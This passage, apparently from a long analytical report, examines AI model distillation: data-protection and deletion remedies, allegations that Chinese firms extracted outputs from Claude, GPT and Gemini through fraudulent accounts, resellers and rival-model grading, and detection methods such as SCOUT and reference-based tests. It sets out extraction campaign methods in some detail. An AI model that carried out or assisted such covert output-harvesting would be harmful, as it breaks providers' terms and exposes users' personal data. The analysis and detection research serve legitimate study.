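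The opinion could apply to distillation in two ways. A company that acquires the teacher and runs it to generate training data is using a model that holds personal data, so it would have to make the check. If the generated text names real people, training on it is a new use of personal data and needs its own legal basis. But if the text contains no personal data and nobody can extract any from the student, distillation would have worked as a form of anonymisation, and how the teacher was trained would seem not to affect whether the student can be used lawfully.

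Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments suggest caution about that last possibility, because a teacher's probabilities can carry memorised items that are missing from the student's training data. To find out whether a student is anonymous, a regulator would have to test it, and ideally learn whether it was trained on the teacher's probabilities or only on text.

The opinion allows far more flexibility in remedies than the FTC's orders. A regulator may issue a fine, temporarily restrict use of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It can consider how serious the violation is, the amount of personal data, the cost and feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would solve the problem. National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes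 that Italy's data protection code prohibits the use of unlawfully processed data.

### Whether the rules should reach further

The main argument for extending these rules to derived material is that they are otherwise easy to escape. A developer could train a teacher on forbidden data, distil it into a student and then delete the teacher. The developer would comply with a narrow deletion order but keep much of the benefit. Distillation requires little enough compute, compared with pre-training, to make this practical. Chopra's objection to letting companies keep algorithms built on deceptively obtained data also applies to the student.

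Adobe could ask contributors which generator they used, and company B could ask company A what data its model was trained on, but neither has much reason to ask if the answer can never cause trouble. The EDPB's approach gives buyers a reason to ask, and sellers who can document their data would gain an advantage.

However, a rule that covered all derived material would soon apply to nearly everyone, because model-written text is all over the web and a phrase like "in whole or in part" sets no minimum amount. If one freezer manual among trillions of words is enough, then every model that learned from company A's guides, and every model that learned from those models, is in breach. Copyright law leaves facts free partly so that people can build on what they read. A rule that forbade anything derived from a protected work would let the publisher stop others from using the facts about the gasket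 fault, a power it could never have had over a human repair technician.

Company B is the hardest case. It used a dataset with an open licence and did not knowingly break any rule. Under US copyright law, good faith may reduce the damages but is not a defence to infringement, so company B is safe mainly because the guides no longer resemble the manual. If an Everalbum-style order applied to it, company B would lose its whole model because of a page it had never seen, even though the model learned almost nothing else from the manual.

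Broad liability could also discourage developers from disclosing where their training data came from. Claimants can trace the data more easily when a developer names every generator than when it writes only "synthetic data". The developers of Apertus and K2-Horizon, who publish what their models trained on, would therefore be easier to sue than a company that publishes nothing.

Deletion is easier to justify against the developer who broke the rule, and against anyone who knowingly helped it keep the benefit, even if the surviving model is a student. For everyone else, it seems fairer to ask, as the EDPB does, what the user could have known and what remedy would be proportionate than to apply a rule based only on origin. Company B might then keep its model but have to leave the guides out of the next one once it had good reason to believe they came from the manual.

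But the publisher would first have to give it that reason. If the guides share no wording with the manual, the best proof is in company A's training files, and company B has no more right to inspect them than the publisher does.

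## Accusations that frontier developers trained on rivals' outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission, and the US government has since made similar accusations. A company that sells access to a language model is better placed to find proof of such copying than a publisher, who has to look in other people's files. Every question arrived at the company's own servers, and it can look up the account that asked.

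Most of the accusations combine three claims: a company collected a rival's outputs, it trained a model on them, and this training explains why the model is so good. So far there is strong evidence of collection, uneven evidence of training, and very little evidence of how much the training improved the models.

### The first complaints about DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

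A year later, OpenAI took its complaint to the House Select Committee on China in a letter of February 2026. It mentioned evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation", as Just Security reports. This second claim covers the collection of outputs and the employees' intent, but not which DeepSeek models, if any, learned from them.

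Anthropic published its own accusation the same month. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic also wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

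### The charges widen

On 23 April 2026, the heads of US federal agencies received a memo from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. He accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He named no company. The State Department issued a worldwide alert about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that month, according to Daily AI Bites (2026), a small news site.

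The accusations then became more specific. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions with Claude over six weeks. The security news site CyberScoop repeats these figures. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of trying to copy features of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also matched student models with teacher models in unusual detail. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists several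 pairings, including Fable 5 as a teacher for Moonshot's Kimi K3, GPT-4o for its Kimi K2, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for Z.AI's reasoning models.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them, and that the agencies called even awareness only "likely".

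In its September report on misuse, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies. One of them, Zhipu, is the company that trades abroad as Z.AI.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
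| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Sent selected customers' requests to Claude and collected its reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning and had Claude grade and clean training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions to Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude |
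| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Resold access to American models through a shell company |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the 151 million exchanges it now attributes to Alibaba relate to the 28.8 million it reported in June.

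On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot as well, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The Spanish news site Qué! adds that OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot for distillation during July.

### What a provider's logs can show

A provider can record each question and answer, along with the account, payment details, network address and time. But the accused companies mostly reached the American models through resellers and accounts opened under false identities, so the provider still has to work out who sent the questions.

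Some of the links that Anthropic describes in its February post are convincing. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use.

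Attribution is less certain when companies share a reseller. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It doesn't say how it divided this traffic when it counted each company's exchanges.

Outsiders can't check any of this. In the same September report, Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps and lists web domains and a network address that other investigators can look up, but it lists nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the logs, which contain private conversations and would show future distillers what to avoid, but as a result it holds nearly all the evidence for its accusations.

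The government advisory is only partly independent confirmation. It repeats the detail that MiniMax switched within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, so at least some of its evidence probably came from the companies. Still, large-scale collection very likely happened, because several providers have reported similar campaigns and Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

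A provider's logs don't show whether the recipient of an answer trained on it, used it to test a product, passed it to a customer or threw it away. Over ten days, for example, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed customers the answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. The total of 23 million exchanges is therefore not a count of training examples.

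### From collected answers to training data

Sometimes the distiller also uses the provider's model for programming, which lets the provider see more of the distiller's work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. In such a case, the provider's logs could contain the training code, which is much better evidence of distillation than a large number of questions.

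Anthropic also says Alibaba converted the collected reasoning into fine-tuning examples and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training.

The advisory's claims about DeepSeek do not fully match the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld's summary, a campaign since late 2024 contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and its targets included Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of these four models came out, so they can only have contributed to later versions that kept the same names. Of the listed teachers, only the GPT-4 models could have taught the originals.

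The agencies call DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from "extensive malicious distillation". The figure became famous with the original V3, which predates the teachers released in 2025, so those teachers don't support the criticism.

The charge that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5 also has insufficient support. Anthropic says in its September report that most of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable it describes to Zhipu. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the charge. That article came before the advisory, OpenAI's accusation, and a paper by eight outside researchers that, according to The Stack, implicated Kimi and one of Z.AI's models.

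The clearest evidence of training on rivals' outputs comes from Chinese researchers who described doing it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages. The team then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples.

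Alibaba researchers described a more systematic version in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model that coordinates programming agents. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) recounts an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which Reuters found similar work by researchers linked to the Chinese military.

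These papers settle whether the models they describe were trained on rivals' outputs, but they mostly cover specialised or smaller models, and none covers a flagship such as Kimi K3. The researchers published this openly and apparently saw nothing to hide, which complicates the picture of a secret campaign. Some of the work may also have been within OpenAI's terms, which restrict the use of outputs for competing models but allow exceptions.

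### Conversations bought from a reseller

A developer can get a rival's outputs by buying logs of other people's conversations with the rival's model. Resellers of access to Claude relay messages between users and Anthropic, so they can save both sides of every conversation. Anthropic says some resellers do this without their users' knowledge and sell the logs to AI developers. SenseTime allegedly bought such logs from data vendors.

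Only the vendor's and the reseller's records connect Anthropic's data to SenseTime's. Anthropic's records would show real people asking ordinary questions through a reseller, with no sign that SenseTime would ever receive the answers. SenseTime's files would contain conversations bought from a vendor, which might have removed every mention of Claude before the sale. In a simple data declaration, SenseTime could truthfully describe them as "purchased data".

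Buying from a reseller also changes the legal position. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a buyer who never opened an account with Anthropic may not have broken its terms, even if the reseller did. The buyer's position would be much like company B's, except that a professional AI developer could probably guess where the conversations came from.

MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller. According to Anthropic, a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' conversations with the models. That is plausible, though reselling access can also be a business in itself.

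When a company relays its own customers' requests, the teacher can be even harder to identify from the records. Someone who asked Kimi a question and got Claude's answer would have seen Kimi's name above it. If Moonshot stored the exchange under that name, a later training set described as "conversations with Kimi users" would contain Claude's writing, and an auditor who compared the description with the files would find no discrepancy. Anthropic's account suggests that the staff who built the training data knew Claude had written the answers, since they made a tool to extract its reasoning from the saved exchanges, but employees who reused the same logs two years later might not know.

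According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved users' sessions with its own MiMo models, later fed them to Claude, and used Claude's outputs to create training data. Most of this activity began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and extended the trial partly to collect the sessions.

The relayed and replayed conversations also contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. A student trained on them could therefore learn from two kinds of prohibited data, a rival's outputs and the personal data of its developer's own customers.

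### A rival's model as the judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Someone or something has to judge which answers are better, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude for some of this judging. DeepSeek's requests included grading answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

Suppose the student writes an answer y to a question x, and Claude gives it the score r. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the student's weights θ then change by

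Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the student assigned to its own answer, b is the average score of its answers to that question, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in weight space that makes the answer more probable. The update makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

The student model writes all of the answer y, and Claude contributes only the score r, which the developer can delete after training. A developer can also keep the best-scoring answers and use them for ordinary fine-tuning. The final dataset then contains only the student's own text, with no scores.

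A score carries little information. If all the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February had been scores from one to ten, they would have contained at most about 500,000 bits, or 62 kilobytes. A judge also can't teach a fact that the student never writes, so if company B's model never suggested the door gasket, no score could reward it for doing so. But a judge can pass on standards, such as what counts as a sound proof or a well-organised program, which the student may already be able to meet some of the time. The experiments with logit-linear selection showed that choosing among existing texts is enough to pass on a preference.

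According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to improve its model's cybersecurity skills by building puzzles from public data about software flaws, having another American company's best model solve them, and using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. A declaration listing the source of every text in the training set would include the model that solved the puzzles but not Claude.

### How much the students gained

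A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The official's view has some circumstantial support. Just Security cites estimates that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent, yet Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average since 2023. Distillation is a good candidate to explain how Chinese developers keep up with less computing capacity, but so are better algorithms and smuggled or rented chips, which the article also discusses. Just Security concedes that the gain from any particular distillation campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

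Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This is the right kind of experiment, but Anthropic gives no details of it, just as it gives none for its claim about dangerous capabilities. The result would depend heavily on the student model and the computing power available to train it, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

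The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 36 trillion that went into Qwen3. But that would be an enormous collection for fine-tuning, for which the Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples.

The fact that a model is weaker than its alleged teachers does little to show whether it was distilled from them. Kratsios wrote in April that foreign actors can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A distilled model would probably trail its teachers, but so would a model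 that a company with fewer chips had built without distillation.

A developer's dependence on rivals' outputs is easier to judge when it can get fewer of them. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.AI depended on American outputs enough for their loss to disrupt its schedule. But this rests on one anonymous source, and a delay doesn't show how good the model would have been without the outputs. The same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design made it as good as models about three or four times that size.

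### The replies

The Chinese embassy called the April charges "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September a spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, and Moonshot had not replied to CyberScoop's request in July either. The lack of response proves nothing, but it leaves the public without a detailed alternative explanation for the traffic.

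Chinese regulators gave a more substantial answer in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned them that some of the collection of model outputs might be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, the state-run newspaper China Daily ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

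The regulators are right that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic says so too, and the US agencies object only to what they consider malicious distillation on an industrial scale. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but found no written government instruction for companies to distil American models. The disagreement is about fraudulent access and broken terms of service, and the argument that everyone distils doesn't answer that part of the accusation.

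Distillation between companies is common in the United States too. CyberScoop notes that AI companies and open-source groups often distil other developers' systems as part of legitimate work. The public accusations name only Chinese companies, but providers choose which customers to accuse, so the absence of American names is weak evidence that American rivals do nothing similar. Nvidia responded to OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot by calling the practice "competition", according to Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026).

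Critics also point to what the accusers stand to gain. Anthropic has asked Congress for tighter controls on advanced computing, which would hold back the companies it accuses. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps $1 trillion. But the accusations could hurt the sale. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told Osmonbekov that investors might conclude that rivals can easily copy Anthropic's product, and he expected this worry to outweigh the benefit of looking strategically important. Anthropic's self-interest gives more reason to doubt its claims about ability than to doubt its counts of exchanges, since other companies have reported similar traffic.

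The complaint about hypocrisy is harder to dismiss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes how commentators responded to Anthropic's first accusation by bringing up the books it had downloaded from pirate libraries and a separate case about scraping Reddit. The dispute over books resembles the one over distillation. Anthropic's settlement with the authors was over how it had obtained their books, not over training on them, and it now accepts distillation as a method but objects to how its rivals obtained the outputs. Anthropic's past conduct has no bearing on whether its accusations are true, but it makes it awkward for the company to argue that its outputs deserve stronger protection than the books it trained on.

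### What Washington has done

As the government's first response, Kratsios promised in his April memo to tell American companies what the government knew about the campaigns and to help them develop defences. The think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memo also needed ways to hold the distillers accountable.

In the September advisory, the agencies recommended better detection and more information sharing between companies. More contentiously, they recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. They also recommended that companies inform legitimate researchers of any such change. But SecureWorld points out that a large business customer or a benchmarking project can look much like a distiller. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and have no way to find out why.

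A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require assessments of these campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

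The Commerce Department could act without a new law by putting companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. The department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, so evidence that a company collected a rival's outputs might be enough. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the department had listed no company over distillation as of October.

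Export controls did not cover the practice. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told Osmonbekov. The department instead restricted the computing power that distillers need. A rule in force since 19 November requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule applies whether or not anyone can prove what Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. If Moonshot completely loses access to that overseas computing power, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times.

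## Tests for distillation that need no planted mark

A provider's logs can show who collected its answers, but usually not whether anyone trained on them. Some of that evidence may be in the student's ordinary behaviour, as traces of the teacher that nobody planted. These traces are called passive signals, and anyone who can question the student can look for them without seeing its developer's files. They are hard to interpret because two models can resemble each other for many reasons.

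### Wrong names and familiar phrases

A student model can learn to identify itself as its teacher, because a model learns who made it only from its training data and instructions. *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a forum post from 2026, opens with a joke about an expensive new model that "introduces itself as 'Claude from Anthropic' on day one". But a developer who never queried Claude could also produce such a model, because people post conversations with Claude on the web and developers pre-train on web pages. Developers can also easily remove these self-identifications from the training data, so a model that names its maker correctly may still be Claude's student.

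A shared stock phrase can also suggest distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, found "I hope it is correct" in 140 of Llama 3 70B's answers to 200 mathematics problems. A student model that often uses the same phrase is worth investigating, but two models can share a phrase because both learned it from a third model or the same public dataset. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, warn that distillation can make models more alike. If so, a resemblance between two models becomes weaker evidence that one was distilled from the other as distillation becomes more common.

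Measuring how closely a student's text resembles a teacher's does little to identify which teacher trained it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the outputs of five larger teachers. On general instructions, a student of Llama 3 8B had a word overlap of 0.26 with its teacher and 0.27 with Mixtral, which had not trained it. Classifiers that used only such similarity scored 0.49 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Picking the teacher that assigned the highest probability to the student's text also failed, and Gemma assigned low probabilities to its own student's summaries.

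### Grammatical patterns

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success when they looked at grammar instead of words. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. They took the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' writing, trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by these sequences, and ran it on the students' writing. Its accuracy was 51 to 71 percent, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A classifier that used sequences of words was usually a little worse, at 44 to 68 percent.

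This classifier always picks one of its five candidates, so it picks a wrong one if the true teacher isn't on the list or the model had no teacher. Many tests have this design because it avoids the hard step of setting an absolute threshold for how much similarity counts as distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection* (2025), which deals with image models, notes that comparing candidates requires no such threshold. Anyone accusing a developer of distillation would still need to set one.

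### Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself

Predictability is a poor guide partly because some teachers write text that every model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier checkpoint of the suspect model, which they call the reference. They collect each candidate teacher's answers to a set of public prompts and calculate

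score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

ℓ_S is the average of −log p over the tokens of a teacher's answers, where p is the probability that the suspect gives each token. ℓ_R is the same average for the reference. A high score means that the suspect's later training made this teacher's answers more predictable.

Suppose ℓ_S is 0.60 for Llama's answers and 0.90 for those of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and the reference's values are 0.65 and 1.30, respectively. The scores are then 0.05 for Llama and 0.40 for GPT-OSS, so GPT-OSS is the more likely teacher, even though the suspect predicts Llama's answers better.

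The researchers trained 24 small students, using four base models, three teachers and two sets of mathematics prompts, and kept the 19 that improved at mathematics. The candidate teachers were the three actual teachers and a fourth model. The method ranked the true teacher first for all 19 students, while ranking by predictability without the reference did so for two. In one base model, the signal appeared after training on 32 of a teacher's answers. The method also ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among ten candidates for all seven public models in the test that were openly distilled from it.

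The test can return "none of these" because Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two separate sets of prompts. With this rule, the test detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama, which does not. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher, but it did in five of 19 cases when they had used only students of other teachers. An investigator who suspects a newly released teacher will probably have only students of other teachers to set the margin with.

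The test also depends on a suitable reference model. When the researchers replaced an instruction-tuned reference with a base model, they could no longer identify GPT-OSS as the teacher of a Llama student. The test identified the teacher of only three of 12 models when Jang and colleagues used references that had already learned from the teacher.

Access to the teacher's reasoning matters even more. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the test failed for all seven public models. OpenAI's o1 doesn't show its original reasoning, so outsiders can't properly test whether a model was distilled from it. OpenAI could run the test with its own records, but outsiders would have to trust the result, much as they have to trust a provider's logs.

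Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed training data. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with the November 2024 preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly highest. The dates fit, since R1 was released in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, which is consistent with OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek. But the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, so the scores reflect everything DeepSeek changed between the two, including the web text it collected. For GPT-OSS, the researchers had no suitable reference, so they used the old GPT-2 XL. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, a result they call highly uncertain. They regard all three cases as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study.

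A separate clue is that o1 and its successor o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much the change raised a student's loss relative to its reference. For four students of o1, the increase was between 0.057 and 0.073. Most of the other models stayed close to zero, but Gemma 3 12B reached 0.037, although nobody expected it to have learned from o1. R1 reached 0.94, but its reference was so different that this figure is hard to compare with the others.

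### SCOUT

An outside tester may have neither token probabilities nor old checkpoints, so Jang and colleagues designed a test called SCOUT, which needs only text. It works in four steps:

1. The tester gives the suspect and every candidate the same prompts, usually 200, and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
2. Software counts sequences of three to five parts of speech and averages the counts into a profile of each candidate. It ignores the 15 percent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
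3. It measures how far the suspect's answers are from each profile, then adjusts for how far the other candidates are from it.
4. It names the closest candidate, or none if the runner-up is almost as close.

The adjustment in step 3 is

Z(S, T) = [D(S, T) − average D(T′, T)] / σ(T)

D(S, T) is the average distance between suspect S and the profile of candidate T. The average in the formula covers all the other candidates T′, and σ(T) is the spread of their distances. A very negative Z means that the suspect is closer to T than models in the pool usually are. Without this adjustment, a candidate with an ordinary style would look like the teacher of every suspect.

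Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 19 students trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation, with almost the same design as Rawat's experiment. It detected 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When they removed the true teacher, it made no false accusations in either group. They also ran the reference-based test on their mathematics students and got worse results than its inventors reported: 11 detections instead of 13, and 10 false accusations instead of five for teachers not used in setting the margin. They may have been biased because they were comparing a competing method with their own, but differences of this size can also arise by chance with so few students.

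Nineteen cases without a false accusation are only limited evidence of a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 15 percent, 19 clean results in a row would occur about one time in 22. The cases also aren't fully independent, since they involve only four base models and three teachers. All of these students had learned from some teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how SCOUT performs on a model that had none.

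SCOUT is also sensitive to its settings. Discarding 25 percent of the patterns instead of 15 raised false accusations among the mathematics students from none to 13 out of 19, or to all 19 with an unfamiliar teacher. At 50 percent, the false accusations disappeared again. Discarding 10 or 15 percent worked in every group, which the researchers call a stable region. An independent test on new models would show whether these settings work elsewhere.

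### Training look-alikes of the suspect

Distillation Lineage Inspector (DLI), by Zeng and colleagues (2026), tests whether a student learned from one suspected teacher. According to Jang and colleagues, even the version that works from text alone requires the tester to distil trial students, known as shadow models, and to train an auditor.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, measured how well a test with shadow models can work. They trained 50 shadow models on the reasoning of a Qwen teacher and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, all from the same Llama base model. For each of 500 questions, they calculated how well a model predicted the teacher's reasoning and whether the result looked more like the distilled group or the independent one:

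λ = log [P(result | distilled) / P(result | independent)]

Using a single question, the test detected fewer than 10 percent of the distilled models at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Summing λ over all the questions separated the two groups completely, so the test detected every distilled model without flagging any independent ones.

Its false positive rate depends on how many innocent shadow models the tester can afford to train. If all M of them have lower totals than the suspect, the p-value is 1/(M + 1). That is about 2 percent with 50 models but 17 percent with five, which is too high to support an accusation. The shadow models here were small, but training 50 models at frontier scale would be extremely expensive.

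Chen and Du also assume that the tester has questions the suspect trained on and trains the shadow models with the suspect's method. A provider with good logs might have such questions, but it would rarely know the training method. The independent models learned from reference answers, not from another teacher's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would wrongly flag a student of a different reasoning model. Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, but the test still caught students trained on the paraphrases at a 5 percent threshold.

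### Tracing single sentences

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, look inside a single answer. They take each sentence that a distilled model writes and calculate how probable it was for the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. To compare sentences of different lengths, they use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The three results place the sentence in one of four groups:

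| Pattern | Group |
|---|---|
| All three models give it about the same probability | Shared |
| The teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does | From the teacher |
| The original student gives it a much higher probability than the teacher does | From the student |
| Teacher and original student roughly agree, but the distilled student differs, usually upwards | Boosted by distillation |

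Two thresholds define "about the same" and "much higher". The researchers applied the method to three public models on hard mathematics and science questions. On average, more than 70 percent of sentences came from the teacher or were boosted by distillation. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans its answer.

This analysis is useful for studying what distillation changes, but it can't establish that distillation happened. It takes the teacher as given, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate. Given the wrong teacher, it would still attribute to that teacher any sentence to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the original student did. One of the three models, LIMO-v2, had several teachers, and the researchers repeated the analysis with different ones.

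The table compares what each test requires and whether it can clear all the candidates.

| Test | What the tester needs | Can it answer "none of these teachers"? | False accusations in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar classifier (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Text from the suspect and the candidates | No | Not measured |
| Reference-based test (Rawat and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier checkpoint; the candidates' text, preferably with reasoning | Yes | 0 of 19 with familiar teachers, 5 of 19 with unfamiliar ones |
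| SCOUT (Jang and colleagues) | Text from the suspect and the candidates | Yes | 0 of 19 in mathematics, 0 of 19 in conversation |
| DLI (Zeng and colleagues) | Text can be enough, plus shadow models and a trained auditor | It checks one suspected teacher | No comparable figure |
| Shadow-model test (Chen and Du) | The teacher's reasoning, questions used in training, the suspect's predictions and many shadow models | It can only clear the one teacher it checks | About 2 percent |
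| Sentence tracing (Liu and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the teacher, the original student and the distilled student | No | Not applicable |

### Other explanations for a match

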